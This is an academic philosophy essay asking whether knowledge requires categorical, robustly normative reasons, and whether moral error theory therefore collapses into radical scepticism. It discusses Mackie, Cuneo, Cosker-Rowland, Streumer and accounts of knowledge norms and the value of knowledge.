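# Whether Knowledge Has a Normative Component, and Whether Normative Scepticism Leads to Radical Scepticism

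## Knowledge, reasons and two kinds of scepticism

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what people should believe. Metaethics studies whether any moral claims are true and what could make them true. Both fields use the notion of a reason. Many epistemologists think that knowing something partly consists in having good reason to believe it. Many moral sceptics think that there are no binding reasons, meaning that there is nothing a person ought to do regardless of what they want. Someone who accepts both views seems to face the unwelcome conclusion that nobody knows anything. Philosophers have disputed every step of this inference (the "collapse argument"), and much of the dispute depends on a few terms that have special senses in the two fields.

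### Knowledge and justification

A true belief need not be knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) has the example of William, who tosses a coin and is sure, without any grounds, that it will come up tails. It does come up tails. William was right, but he made a lucky guess and did not know. Plato made a similar point in the *Theaetetus* about a jury that comes to a true opinion only because a lawyer has tricked it with bad arguments. What William and the jury lack, on the usual account, is justification, meaning adequate support for what they believe. Adding this condition gives the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief: a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes that P, and the person is justified in believing that P. ("Traditional" is generous. Its twentieth-century critics did most of the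 work of spelling it out.)

The word "justification" can mislead, since it suggests something that a person does. Most people have never tried to justify their belief that five plus five equals ten, and would not know how, yet they know it. A belief can have the support that knowledge requires without anyone having presented that support. The word also covers two different properties. Suppose that Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. She has propositional justification, since there is good reason for her to believe this, but she lacks doxastic justification, since she does not hold the belief in an appropriate way. Knowledge seems to require doxastic justification. On a common view, a belief has this only if it is based on the person's propositional justification, so anyone who knows something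 has both.

Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realise it. His belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge. Gettier's cases leave open whether justification is necessary for knowledge. Most epistemologists have continued to think that it is, and many looked for a fourth condition to add.

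Philosophers disagree about what justification consists in. Internalists hold that it depends wholly on states internal to the believer. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for instance, say that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the believer's evidence, and that this evidence depends only on the believer's own mental states. Externalists hold that facts outside the believer can matter as well. The standard example is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Reliabilists say that a child who recognises her mother's face has a justified belief because face recognition is mostly accurate, and that she needs no opinion about how it works. Some reliabilists replace justification with reliability in the analysis of knowledge, and on their view it is no longer obvious that reasons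 have anything to do with knowledge.

### Reasons and their authority

The word "reason" can refer to a mere explanation, as in "rust was the reason the bridge fell". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing, believing or feeling something. Such reasons have weight but are not always decisive. In *The Varieties of Normativity*, Baker gives the example of someone who has a reason to keep working (more work would get done) and a reason to take a nap (napping is pleasant), and who has to weigh them. A wet pavement is an epistemic reason to believe that it has rained, because it counts in favour of the belief by bearing on whether it is true. An offer of money for believing that it has rained is not an epistemic reason, because it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A normative fact is a fact about what someone ought, or has reason, to do or believe.

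Some reasons depend on a person's aims. Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) gives the example of a traveller whom we advise to take a certain train because we think he is going home. If he turns out to be going somewhere else, we withdraw the advice. Immanuel Kant called such requirements hypothetical imperatives and contrasted them with categorical ones, which hold whatever the person wants. Moral requirements seem categorical. We don't withdraw the claim that a man should not murder children when we learn that he enjoys it and that sparing them would serve none of his desires. Similarly, a hypothetical reason is one that a person has because of some desire, aim or role, and a categorical reason is one that a person has regardless of these.

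Foot's paper is a famous challenge to this contrast. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, and the rule still applies to someone who thinks it is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not withdraw the statement on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and does not care. These requirements, too, apply to people whatever they want. Yet hardly anyone thinks they have the dignity that Kant claimed for morality, because a person can sensibly ask why he should bother with etiquette at all. Foot says that considerations of etiquette lack "automatic reason-giving force". She concluded that moral judgements have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette do, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* notes that she later revised her position on whether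 moral judgements necessarily supply reasons.

Metaethicists now usually describe what etiquette lacks by distinguishing formal from robust normativity. Any standard that a person can satisfy or fail to satisfy has formal normativity, including the rules of chess, the law and the criteria of a beauty contest. Robust normativity, which Baker and others call authoritative, is real authority over what we do or believe. A father who makes an illegal chess move so that his daughter can win has broken the rules but may have made no real mistake, whereas someone who ignores a robust requirement has made one. Baker points out that this distinction is not the same as Kant's. If "categorical" means only that a requirement holds whatever a person cares about, then the rules of chess and etiquette are categorical but not robust. The collapse argument therefore has to concern reasons that are both categorical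 and robustly normative, since the moral sceptic does not deny that chess has rules.

It is hard to define robust normativity without circularity. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) imagine that Jacob writes a list of rules for visitors to his treehouse, one of which is to speak in rhyme. Most people immediately see the difference between what a visitor should do by Jacob's rules and what the visitor "really and truly" should do, but that phrase does not explain the difference. Nor do "ought" and "reason", because there are also treehouse oughts and legal reasons. Someone might conclude that morality requires them to stay and help, while prudence favours taking the money and running, and then ask what, given all this, they ought to do. McPherson suggests that a robust "ought" is the kind suited to settling that question. Baker doubts that there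 is a clear idea here to define, which matters because a premise about robust reasons can be no clearer than the notion of robustness. Still, the contrast between morality and chess is clear enough to state the positions.

### Moral scepticism and error theory

Nelson (1998), in *Moral scepticism*, distinguishes sceptics who say that we cannot get the evidence needed to justify moral judgements from more radical ones who say that there are no moral truths to know. The milder sceptic can accept that slavery is wrong and deny only that anyone knows it. The radical sceptic also denies moral knowledge, but as a consequence of denying moral truth, since nobody can know what is not true. Normative scepticism extends both doubts beyond morality. It is the view that either there are no robustly normative facts or we cannot know any.

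Someone can reject objective moral facts without being a sceptic in either sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares moral facts, as some philosophers conceive of them, with the price of a diamond. Whether a diamond is worth $1,000 depends on what people think it is worth, but people can still know that it is worth that much. A philosopher who thinks that moral facts depend on us in a similar way can accept that people have plenty of moral knowledge.

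J. L. Mackie, an Oxford philosopher, made the best-known case against the existence of moral facts in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He argued that objective values, if they existed, would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and he gave two pictures of what they would have to be like. One was Plato's Form of the Good: anyone acquainted with it would pursue it, whatever their desires. The other came from Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher, who thought that some actions are necessarily fitting in some situations, so that the situation itself demands the action. Mackie argued that we would need a special faculty, unlike our ordinary ways of finding things out, to detect such values. He concluded that we have no good grounds to believe in them.

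On Plato's picture, values are odd because knowing them moves people to act, while on Clarke's they are odd because people are required to act on them whether or not they are moved to. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, finds it more charitable to read Mackie in Clarke's way. That reading also fits Mackie's later remark that the reasons in question are independent of the agent's desires or purposes. Mackie accepted that institutions such as chess and promising give people reasons that do not depend on their current desires, so long as we remember that human thought and practice make up the institution. He rejected requirements that hold apart from all institutions. In the terms used above, he accepted formal normativity and denied the robust kind.

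*The Argument from Queerness* explains that objective values would be strange in a way that nothing in a scientific picture of the world is, not even quarks or black holes. The kind of strangeness matters because modern physics is full of strange things, so strangeness alone would be a weak objection. Critics have replied that values are more ordinary than this. Some compare them to colours. They say that to be valuable is to appear valuable to competent judges in favourable circumstances, much as to be red is to look red in standard conditions. Others identify values with natural properties, as chemists identify water with H2O. But values of either sort might lack the authority that made Mackie suspicious, in which case these critics have perhaps not defended what he denied.

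Mackie's position is the model for moral error theory, which combines a claim about a concept with a claim about the world. *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a lecture handout, illustrates this structure with phlogiston. Phlogiston is by definition a substance that all flammable bodies contain and give off when they burn. No such substance exists, so there is no phlogiston. The moral error theorist likewise holds that moral claims imply categorical reasons, and that there are no categorical reasons. Both claims are necessary. A philosopher who thinks that morality never involved categorical reasons can agree that there are none and still call cruelty wrong, while one who thinks that there are such reasons can accept the conceptual claim without becoming an error theorist.

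Summaries of error theory tend to overstate it slightly. *Metaethics* (2011), an introductory book, states that on this theory all our moral judgements are false. But if nothing is wrong, then "it is not the case that failing one's students for fun is wrong" should be true, and on some theories of language a sentence about a non-existent property is neither true nor false. It is safer to say that no claim attributing a moral property to something is true. Error theory also does not imply that everything is permitted, since permissibility is one of the properties that error theorists deny. Philosophers also dispute whether Mackie himself was an error theorist, and *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he never denied the existence of moral facts in general. The collapse argument does not depend on who is right, because later philosophers have certainly held the view attributed to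 him.

### Radical scepticism

Radical scepticism is the view that nobody knows anything, or almost anything. Its most familiar defence today uses the idea of a brain in a vat, whose experiences all come from a computer and match those of an ordinary life:

1. You do not know that you are not a handless brain in a vat.
2. If you know that you have hands, then you know that you are not a handless brain in a vat.
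3. So you do not know that you have hands.

The belief about hands could be replaced with almost any other belief about the world around you. The first line is plausible because the brain's experiences would be just like yours. In support of the second, Keith DeRose points out how bad it sounds to say that George knows that he has hands but does not know that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon (an older device that plays the same role as the vat). Many philosophers prefer to resist the first line. On Ernest Sosa's account, a belief is safe if it is true in all nearby possible situations in which the person holds it. If there are no vats or demons near George's world, his belief that he is not being deceived is safe, even though he has no special access to that fact.

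All of this concerns how well placed we are to find out about the world, and the argument usually runs from general scepticism to moral scepticism. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) points out that any reason to doubt that we know anything is also a reason to doubt that we have moral knowledge, whereas a person can seriously doubt morality without doubting that they have hands. Most moral sceptics take themselves to be in this position. They trust physics and their own eyes, and often use scientific findings to argue against moral facts.

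The collapse argument threatens the view that someone can give up moral facts and keep ordinary knowledge, and it does not rely on the possibility that we are brains in vats. Error theorists reject moral facts because those facts would involve reasons that hold whatever a person cares about. But reasons for belief seem to be much the same. A man with compelling evidence that his business is failing has reason to believe it, even if he would rather not know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022), Terence Cuneo, who defends such facts, holds that the man has this reason whether or not he cares about believing what is true. If there are no reasons of that kind, and if knowledge requires them, then nobody knows even that he has hands.

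## The argument that without normative reasons nobody knows anything

The collapse argument has four premises:

1. If someone knows something, there is epistemic justification for believing it.
2. If there is epistemic justification for believing something, there is an epistemic reason to believe it.
3. Epistemic reasons are categorical, robustly normative reasons.
4. There are no categorical, robustly normative reasons.

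The conclusion is that nobody knows anything. Suppose that a person S knows a proposition P. By Premise 1, there is epistemic justification for S to believe P. By Premise 2, there is then an epistemic reason for S to believe P, and by Premise 3 this reason is categorical and robustly normative. But by Premise 4 there are no such reasons, so S does not know P. The same reasoning applies to every person and every proposition. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

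A woman remembers her phone number, has recited it hundreds of times, and people she has given it to get through to her. We would normally say that she knows the number. Her memory and the calls justify her in believing that it is hers, because they count in favour of believing it. They would do so even if she hated the number and wanted a different one, so the reason they give her looks categorical. If there are no categorical reasons, they give her no reason to believe that the number is hers, so she has no justification for believing it and does not know it. She would still recite the right digits and her friends would still reach her, but her belief would be no more justified than William's lucky guess about the coin.

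### Why the premises seem true

*Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* (Cosker-Rowland 2013, cited in older works under the surname Rowland) gives most of the standard support for the first three premises. One reason to accept Premise 1 is that it sounds absurd to say that Amy knows she was at her friend's house yesterday but has no justification for believing it. Similarly, people who know that it is raining have some justification for believing it, such as having seen the rain through the window, heard it on the roof or just come in from it. The justification also has to be epistemic. If someone's only ground for believing that their partner is faithful is that the belief makes them happier, they do not know that their partner is faithful.

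Cosker-Rowland says that epistemologists seem to universally accept Premise 1. That is a little too strong, since some reliabilists say that knowledge does not require justification. Cosker-Rowland thinks they only mean that a person can know something without being justified in believing that their belief came from a reliable process. Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge cannot be analysed into simpler parts, still accepts that it entails some justification. But a reliabilist whose analysis of knowledge leaves out justification altogether has no obvious need for Premise 1, whatever most reliabilists have meant.

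Premise 2 is close to a truism. It would be odd to say that someone is justified in believing that dinosaurs once roamed the earth even though there is no reason for anyone to believe it. Cosker-Rowland finds it plausible that epistemic justifications simply are epistemic reasons, but the premise requires only that justification never occurs without a reason. On this view, opponents have to explain why the premise is false. Reliabilists might point to the child who recognises her mother's face, since it is not obvious which consideration would be her reason.

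Two examples support Premise 3. If two people see a child close to drowning, both have a moral reason to try to save the child, however much their desires, interests and goals differ. Similarly, the existence of dinosaur bones is a reason to believe that dinosaurs once roamed the earth, even for someone who would rather not believe it. In both examples, the reason remains when we vary only what people want. For beliefs, this means keeping evidence and background beliefs fixed, since someone who has never heard of fossils may have different reasons from a palaeontologist. But two people with the same evidence and background beliefs seem to have the same epistemic reasons, whatever their goals.

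This shows at most that epistemic reasons are categorical, but Premise 3 says that they are also robustly normative. The rules of fashion, such as the ban on white clothes after Labor Day, also apply to people who do not care about them. Cosker-Rowland replies that epistemic reasons do not depend entirely on a community's conventions, as fashion does. Someone with sufficient evidence has sufficient reason to believe, whatever their community thinks. Richard Joyce, a leading defender of moral error theory, says that moral reasons have a practical "oomph" that etiquette lacks. If "oomph" is just whatever makes moral reasons more binding than etiquette, epistemic reasons seem to have it too.

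We get angry at someone who lets a child drown, but usually not at someone who ignores fossil evidence. Cosker-Rowland accepts this difference but argues that it cannot be what "oomph" means. Moral anger is a response to wrongdoing and neglected duty, whereas error theorists also reject facts about goodness and virtue, and a person can fail to do something good without deserving anger. I find the comparison with fashion more convincing than this reply, though the comparison relies on an intuition about authority that a determined sceptic may not share.

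The case for Premise 4 begins with Mackie's suspicion that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) gives a shorter version, on which reasons for action exist only where some desire or social convention explains why they exist. That claim covers only action, whereas Premise 4 also covers belief. Cosker-Rowland extends the argument to belief by identifying what error theorists doubt. They accept that the child is drowning and that a bystander could swim out, but they doubt that the child's danger counts in favour of swimming out regardless of what the bystander wants. Counting in favour is a relation, and if it is too strange to hold between a fact and an act, it seems equally strange between a fact and a belief.

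### Cuneo's core argument

The materials of the collapse argument come from philosophers who wanted to defend morality. The most developed defence is Cuneo's book *The Normative Web* (2007). Fletcher (2009), in *Uneasy Companions*, sets out its core argument, which has five steps:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
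4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

Cuneo defines moral realism as the view that moral claims are assertions, that some of them are true, and that irreducible moral facts make them true. Epistemic facts include the fact that a belief is justified, irrational, or a case of knowledge. Philosophers call his argument a companions in guilt argument because it defends moral facts by arguing that something we cannot easily give up has the same features that critics object to in moral facts.

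The argument starts with the parity premise. Cuneo lists six features that make philosophers suspicious of moral facts. Two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, and it is mysterious why. Moral facts supposedly motivate people by themselves and provide categorical reasons. It is hard to see how we learn about them or what they explain, and people persistently disagree about them. Cuneo argues that epistemic facts share all six features, so anyone who rejects moral facts for having these features should reject epistemic facts too.

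The parallel holds better for some of these features than for others. James Lenman, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, expects readers to have most doubts about motivation and disagreement. We do not choose our beliefs, so it sounds odd to say that an epistemic reason motivates someone to believe. On disagreement, Cuneo answers that moral and epistemic questions are so intertwined that deep disagreement could hardly be confined to one of them, and he points to disputes about the credibility of religious beliefs. Fletcher is less sure, because although cultures differ in what they treat as evidence, it is hard even to imagine a coherent set of epistemic norms fundamentally unlike ours. The collapse argument avoids these difficulties because it uses only one of the six features, the provision of categorical reasons.

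To defend the existence of epistemic facts, Cuneo asks whether there is any reason to believe epistemic nihilism, his name for the view that there are none. A nihilist who says yes contradicts the view. A nihilist who says no has to accept three undesirable results:

- Epistemic nihilism is "polemically toothless". Nobody makes a rational mistake by rejecting it, and nobody deserves epistemic praise for accepting it.
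- Epistemic nihilism implies a radical scepticism on which nothing has any epistemic merit or demerit.
- Epistemic nihilism implies that there could be no arguments for anything.

None of these results shows that nihilism is false. A theory can be true even if nobody has reason to believe it, and DiDomenico, in *Toothlessness Is Not a Problem for Normative Realism*, quotes Cuneo's own admission that no plausible argument refutes epistemic nihilism without begging the question. The result about arguments is the most doubtful. Cuneo gets it by treating the evidence that premises provide as a reason to believe the conclusion, and Fletcher objects that no nihilist would accept this. A nihilist can offer true premises that support a conclusion while denying that anyone thereby has a reason to believe it. (Cuneo recognises the problem and reformulates the point in a footnote.)

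In *Normative Webs, Thomas Reid and Liturgy*, an interview with Marshall, Cuneo listed knowledge among the epistemic merits, together with justification and warrant. If knowledge is an epistemic merit, and nothing has any epistemic merit, then nobody knows anything. The argument depends on this classification. A philosopher who thinks that knowledge is a natural relation between a mind and a fact, with nothing normative about it, will not agree that there is no knowledge if there are no epistemic merits.

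### Cosker-Rowland's argument from epistemic reasons

Cosker-Rowland does not need to classify knowledge as a merit. The main argument again has five steps:

1. According to moral error theory, there are no categorical reasons.
2. If there are no categorical reasons, there are no epistemic reasons.
3. There are epistemic reasons.
4. So there are categorical reasons.
5. So moral error theory is false.

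Another argument for the existence of epistemic reasons uses Premises 1 and 2 of the collapse argument: knowing something entails epistemic justification for believing it, and this justification entails an epistemic reason to believe it. One piece of knowledge is therefore enough to show that epistemic reasons exist. Cosker-Rowland offers several, including a phone number, the fact that bachelors are not women, and the fact that one does not know everything. The favourite example is knowing, while thinking, that there is thought. A person who believes this cannot be wrong, and if they believe it because they are thinking, they seem to believe it on an appropriate basis.

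Cosker-Rowland says that this is not exactly Cuneo's argument, and the two differ substantially. Cuneo treats scepticism as one of three unwelcome consequences of denying epistemic facts, whereas Cosker-Rowland uses knowledge as the main evidence that epistemic reasons exist. Cosker-Rowland's argument also allows that knowledge itself might not be normative, as long as it entails something that is. A non-normative state can have a normative consequence, at least if nothing else rules this out, so a critic has to attack the links between knowledge, justification and reasons.

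Cuneo also draws a much stronger conclusion, that there are irreducible moral facts, while Cosker-Rowland concludes only that moral error theory, as usually defined, is false. Dinosaur bones could give everyone a categorical reason to believe in dinosaurs even if nobody had a moral reason to save a drowning child. In that case, Cosker-Rowland's argument would refute the general claim that there are no categorical reasons, but it would not show that there are any moral ones.

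### Reading the argument in either direction

Cuneo and Cosker-Rowland both argue by reductio that moral error theory is false because it has an unacceptable consequence. But the four premises of the collapse argument are jointly inconsistent with the claim that somebody knows something, so at least one of these five claims is false, and the argument's validity does not determine which. Someone who is more confident of the premises than of the claim that somebody knows something can accept that nobody knows anything.

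*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) describes a similar standoff between two short arguments. The error theorist argues that moral realism implies categorical normativity, that categorical normativity does not exist, and that moral realism is therefore false. The realist argues that epistemic normativity is categorical, that it exists, and that categorical normativity therefore exists. The realist's conclusion contradicts the error theorist's second premise.

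Some error theorists have in fact accepted the consequence that Cuneo finds intolerable. Streumer (2017), in *Unbelievable Errors*, defends an error theory about all normative judgements, including judgements about reasons for belief. Adding Premises 1 and 2 to this theory yields radical scepticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonas Olson, another error theorist, reversed Cuneo's strategy: he took himself to have established moral error theory on independent grounds and then used parity to infer an epistemic one. (He later rejected the parity between moral and epistemic normativity.)

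Everyday examples are unlikely to persuade such philosophers. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* imagines a traveller who sees on a departure board that a train leaves at 0825. Surely this is a reason to believe that it leaves then, whether or not the traveller wants to believe it. But error theorists already deny that torturing the innocent is wrong, so they will readily deny this too. They can agree that the board is evidence about the train but deny that anyone has a categorical reason to believe what it shows. In the interview with Marshall, Cuneo responds that the arguments for such "scorched-earth" scepticism would have to be very good, and that they are not nearly good enough. This seems the right place for the disagreement, since the question is whether anyone should be more confident of Premise 4 than of knowing their own phone number.

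### Which moral sceptics the argument catches

The collapse argument threatens a moral sceptic only if they accept Premise 4. It clearly threatens someone who rejects moral facts because they cannot see how there could be reasons that hold regardless of what people want, since that objection applies to reasons for belief as well. It also threatens someone who objects to all irreducibly normative properties, if epistemic reasons are irreducibly normative too.

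Other objections are specific to morality. One is that we are so certain of our moral beliefs because morality helped our ancestors survive, which it could have done even if those beliefs were false. Another is that moral codes vary greatly between cultures. Sceptics who rely only on such objections can accept that fossils give everyone a reason to believe in dinosaurs. (Olson uses the evolutionary objection, but he also denies that there are any categorical reasons, so he does not escape Premise 4 this way.) Whether such sceptics should also doubt epistemic facts depends on whether evolution or disagreement undermines those facts too, which the collapse argument does not address. The argument also does not apply to milder sceptics, who deny only moral knowledge.

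The argument does apply to some people who are not error theorists. Subjectivists hold that normative reasons exist but all depend on the attitudes of the people who have those reasons. They accept Premise 4 and may also think that cruelty is wrong. To maintain that people know things, they have to reject Premise 3 by saying that reasons for belief depend on attitudes too.

A sceptic might try to escape by making an exception for reasons to believe. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* illustrates the problem with this through the example of Alice, who does not believe in ghosts or ghouls because they are spooky and spooky things do not exist. When science establishes that there are ghosts, Alice accepts this but still denies that there are ghouls, on the ground that spooky things do not exist. She might be right about ghouls, but she needs a new argument. Likewise, a sceptic who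 accepts even one categorical reason for belief can no longer reject moral reasons simply because they are categorical. The sceptic could say that categorical reasons for action are especially strange, but would then have to explain what makes action special.

### How it differs from scepticism about the external world

The brain-in-a-vat argument compares a good case, in which a person's experiences are accurate, with a bad case, in which the person is a brain in a vat and could not tell the difference. The collapse argument makes no such comparison. It would apply even to someone who was certainly in the good case, because even accurate experiences would give them no reason to believe anything.

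Some familiar replies to scepticism therefore do not help. The collapse sceptic can agree that George's belief that he has hands is true, reliable, and safe in Sosa's sense. But if Premise 1 is correct, George still needs justification to know this, and if Premises 2 to 4 are correct, there is none. Safety would give him knowledge only if a safe belief could be knowledge without justification, in which case Premise 1 is false.

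The collapse argument also covers beliefs that even a brain in a vat could not get wrong, such as the belief that there is thought. A deceived thinker is still thinking, so nobody can hold this belief and be mistaken. Cosker-Rowland infers that we are better placed to resist the collapse argument than to resist scepticism about the external world, because the sceptic has no scenario with which to undermine our knowledge that there is thought. This is a strong point, but the impossibility of error guarantees only that the belief is true. If knowledge also requires a reason and there are no reasons, the belief is not knowledge. Likewise, if nobody knows anything, as the collapse sceptic holds, then the belief that one does not know everything is true but is not knowledge.

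Ordinary sceptics can also allow us something less than knowledge. They might say that we do not know that we have hands but are justified in believing it, or at least have more reason to believe it than to deny it. Premises 2 to 4 rule this out, because they remove justification before the argument reaches knowledge. That leaves true beliefs, reliable ways of forming them, and perhaps evidence, if one thing can be evidence for another without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

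Finally, the collapse argument may show that knowledge is impossible, not merely that nobody has any. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* points out that, on Streumer's view, it is metaphysically necessary that there are no reasons, so nobody could ever have had a reason to believe that they were in pain or had hands. If it is also necessary that knowledge requires such a reason, then nobody could have known anything. This would be true even of someone with better evidence or sharper senses, or someone who believed every truth and no falsehoods. The mere possibility that we are brains in vats does not show that knowledge is impossible, because it leaves open that a person who is not a brain in a vat knows a great deal.

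## What it can mean to call knowledge normative

Whether the collapse argument succeeds depends on how knowledge is connected with reasons. Philosophers who call knowledge "normative" have several different connections in mind:

- Knowledge is a standard for other things. For example, people should assert only what they know.
- Knowledge is valuable. For example, it is better to know the way to the station than to guess it correctly.
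- To call someone a knower is to evaluate them, much as it is to call someone courageous.
- Knowing something entails a normative fact. For example, if Amy knows that it is raining, there is a reason for her to believe that it is.
- Knowing something partly consists in a normative fact. For example, having a reason to believe that it is raining is part of what Amy's knowledge consists in.

To tell these claims apart, suppose the normative sceptic is right that there are no robustly normative facts, but everything that does not depend on such facts stays the same. Would anyone still know anything?

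### Knowledge as a standard

Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence for this rule. G. E. Moore noticed that it sounds absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", though this could well be true. The rule explains why, since the speaker asserts something and then admits to lacking the knowledge required to assert it. People who are asked whether John is in his office often answer "I don't know", although the question was about John, not them. Many people also find it improper to assert flatly that a particular lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery, and an obvious explanation is that nobody knows this before the draw. Other philosophers think that an assertion only has to be true, or reasonable to believe, and some think that the speaker has to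 be certain.

There are similar rules for action and belief. In *Essays on the Nature and Roles of Knowledge*, Hughes (2015) discusses the rule that people may rely on a claim when deciding what to do only if they know it. Critics object that a person can reasonably rely on a well-supported belief that turns out to be false. Defenders reply that this person has broken the rule but has an excuse. Hughes also argues that people may believe something if and only if they know it.

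The rule for belief is hard to state as a duty. Swindlehurst, in *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, considers the version "you ought to believe something if and only if you know it". Anyone who knows something already believes it, so nobody could break this rule. It also does not forbid beliefs that fall short of knowledge, because it implies only that people have no duty to hold them. Swindlehurst prefers a rule that people considering whether something is true ought to believe it if they are in a position to know it, and ought not to believe it otherwise.

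Knowledge could set all these standards without being normative itself. Williamson compares the rule of assertion to the rules of chess, which make chess the game it is. If the comparison is right, the rule may have only formal normativity, which a moral sceptic can accept. If the rule has robust authority, then without robustly normative facts nobody would have a real reason to follow it, but people would know as much as before. Sylvan makes the same point about truth in *Knowledge as a Non-Normative Relation*. Truth is a norm of assertion but is not itself normative, since it would still be true that dogs bark even if nobody had any reason to speak the truth.

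### The value of knowledge

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is better than true belief. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows the way. Plato answers that knowledge is tied down. If the road at first seems to go in the wrong direction, the traveller who knows the way is less likely to lose confidence and turn back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a modern version of the problem, which Linda Zagzebski and others have raised against reliabilism. A good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good coffee, so reliabilists need to explain why a true belief should be better for having come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Some philosophers doubt that knowledge has any special value. Mark Kaplan, for example, thinks it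 does not matter whether our justified true beliefs are Gettier cases.

The value of knowledge, however great, does not support the collapse argument. Kyle (2013), in *Knowledge as a Thick Concept*, observes that diamonds are highly valuable although the concept of a diamond is not evaluative. Schroeder (2015), in *Is Knowledge Normative?*, uses the example of death. The fact that an action would kill you is nearly always a significant reason not to do it, but death is a biological property. If nobody had any reason to avoid death, people would still die. Likewise, if knowledge were not worth having, the traveller could still know the way to Larissa.

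Zagzebski's own solution to the coffee problem is that the state of knowing includes the source of the belief as well as the belief, and that this source can be an intellectual virtue that is valuable in itself. But something can have a valuable part without having a normative part. Sylvan points out that pleasure is good, yet an analysis that mentions pleasure does not thereby mention goodness. If a character trait counted as a virtue only because it was robustly valuable, and knowledge required virtue under that description, there could be no knowledge without robust value. But this would follow from what knowledge requires, and would hold even if knowledge itself were worthless.

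### Knowledge as a thick concept

Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, evaluate things with little description, while thick concepts, such as courageous and cruel, both evaluate and describe. Several philosophers have classified knowledge as thin, but Kyle argues that it is thick. On his view, true belief is the descriptive element of knowledge and justification is the evaluative one.

A thick concept also seems to involve more than the presence of its two elements. A foolhardy person may face risks and be good because she is generous, but that doesn't make her courageous. Similarly, Gettier's Smith has a belief that is both true and justified, but he doesn't know who will get the job. Kyle thinks the Gettier problem is an instance of a general difficulty in analysing thick concepts.

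If nothing is good or bad, some thick concepts may apply to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives an analysis of courage by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. Roughly, a courageous act involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of greater goods, and is good because it does so. If this is correct and nothing is good, no act is courageous. People might still run into burning houses to rescue children, but doing so would not be courageous.

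Other philosophers think that speakers convey the evaluation by using the word, but that it plays no part in making the sentence true. For example, many people reject the sexual morality associated with "chaste". They are reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. This suggests that speakers convey approval by using the word, even in sentences that don't call anyone chaste. If so, Isolde could be chaste even if there is nothing good about being chaste.

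Calling "knows" an evaluative word does not settle whether anyone could know anything if there were no robustly normative facts, because the word could be evaluative in two ways. If justification is part of what makes "Amy knows that it is raining" true, and justification is robustly normative, then the sentence is false without robustly normative facts. But if the evaluation is only the speaker's commendation of Amy, a sceptic can object to the commendation and still agree that she knows.

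It could, however, explain why Premise 1 seems true. Calling an act courageous but not good in any way sounds contradictory, and some philosophers explain this by saying that goodness is part of what "courageous" means. Knowledge without justification may sound absurd for the same reason. But Kyle's argument does not independently support the premise, because he assumes that knowledge entails justification in order to show that knowledge is thick.

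### Entailment and constitution

One thing entails another if the first cannot be the case without the second. Being a horse entails not being a wombat, but not being a wombat isn't part of what it is to be a horse. Constitution is a closer relation. Water consists partly of hydrogen, so nothing can be water without containing hydrogen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers understand the analysis of knowledge as a search for its components, like a chemist's analysis of a sample.

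Knowledge could similarly entail a normative fact without containing it. Some philosophers hold that someone who knows something can make it rational for others to believe it by telling them. Schroeder doubts that having this power is part of what it is to know. More plausibly, a speaker has the power because she knows.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that knowing something entails that there is a robustly normative reason to believe it. The collapse argument needs only this entailment, so it doesn't matter whether that reason would be a component of the knowledge or a consequence of it.

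Silva calls a state constitutively normative if it is grounded in the possession of reasons. Constitution would explain why the entailment holds, because if Amy's knowledge is partly grounded in her having a reason, she cannot have the knowledge without the reason. Sylvan calls the view that knowledge is normative in the same sense as justification "epistemic normativism", and uses the distinction between entailment and constitution to argue against it.

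It is not obvious how to tell whether something has a normative component. Schroeder uses kindness as an example. If being kind is having a strong tendency to empathise with people and act on that empathy, there would still be kind people if there were no normative facts. But if being kind is responding to people with appropriate empathy, nobody could be kind unless some responses were appropriate. Both views are compatible with kindness mattering to us, and the corresponding views of knowledge are both compatible with knowledge mattering to us.

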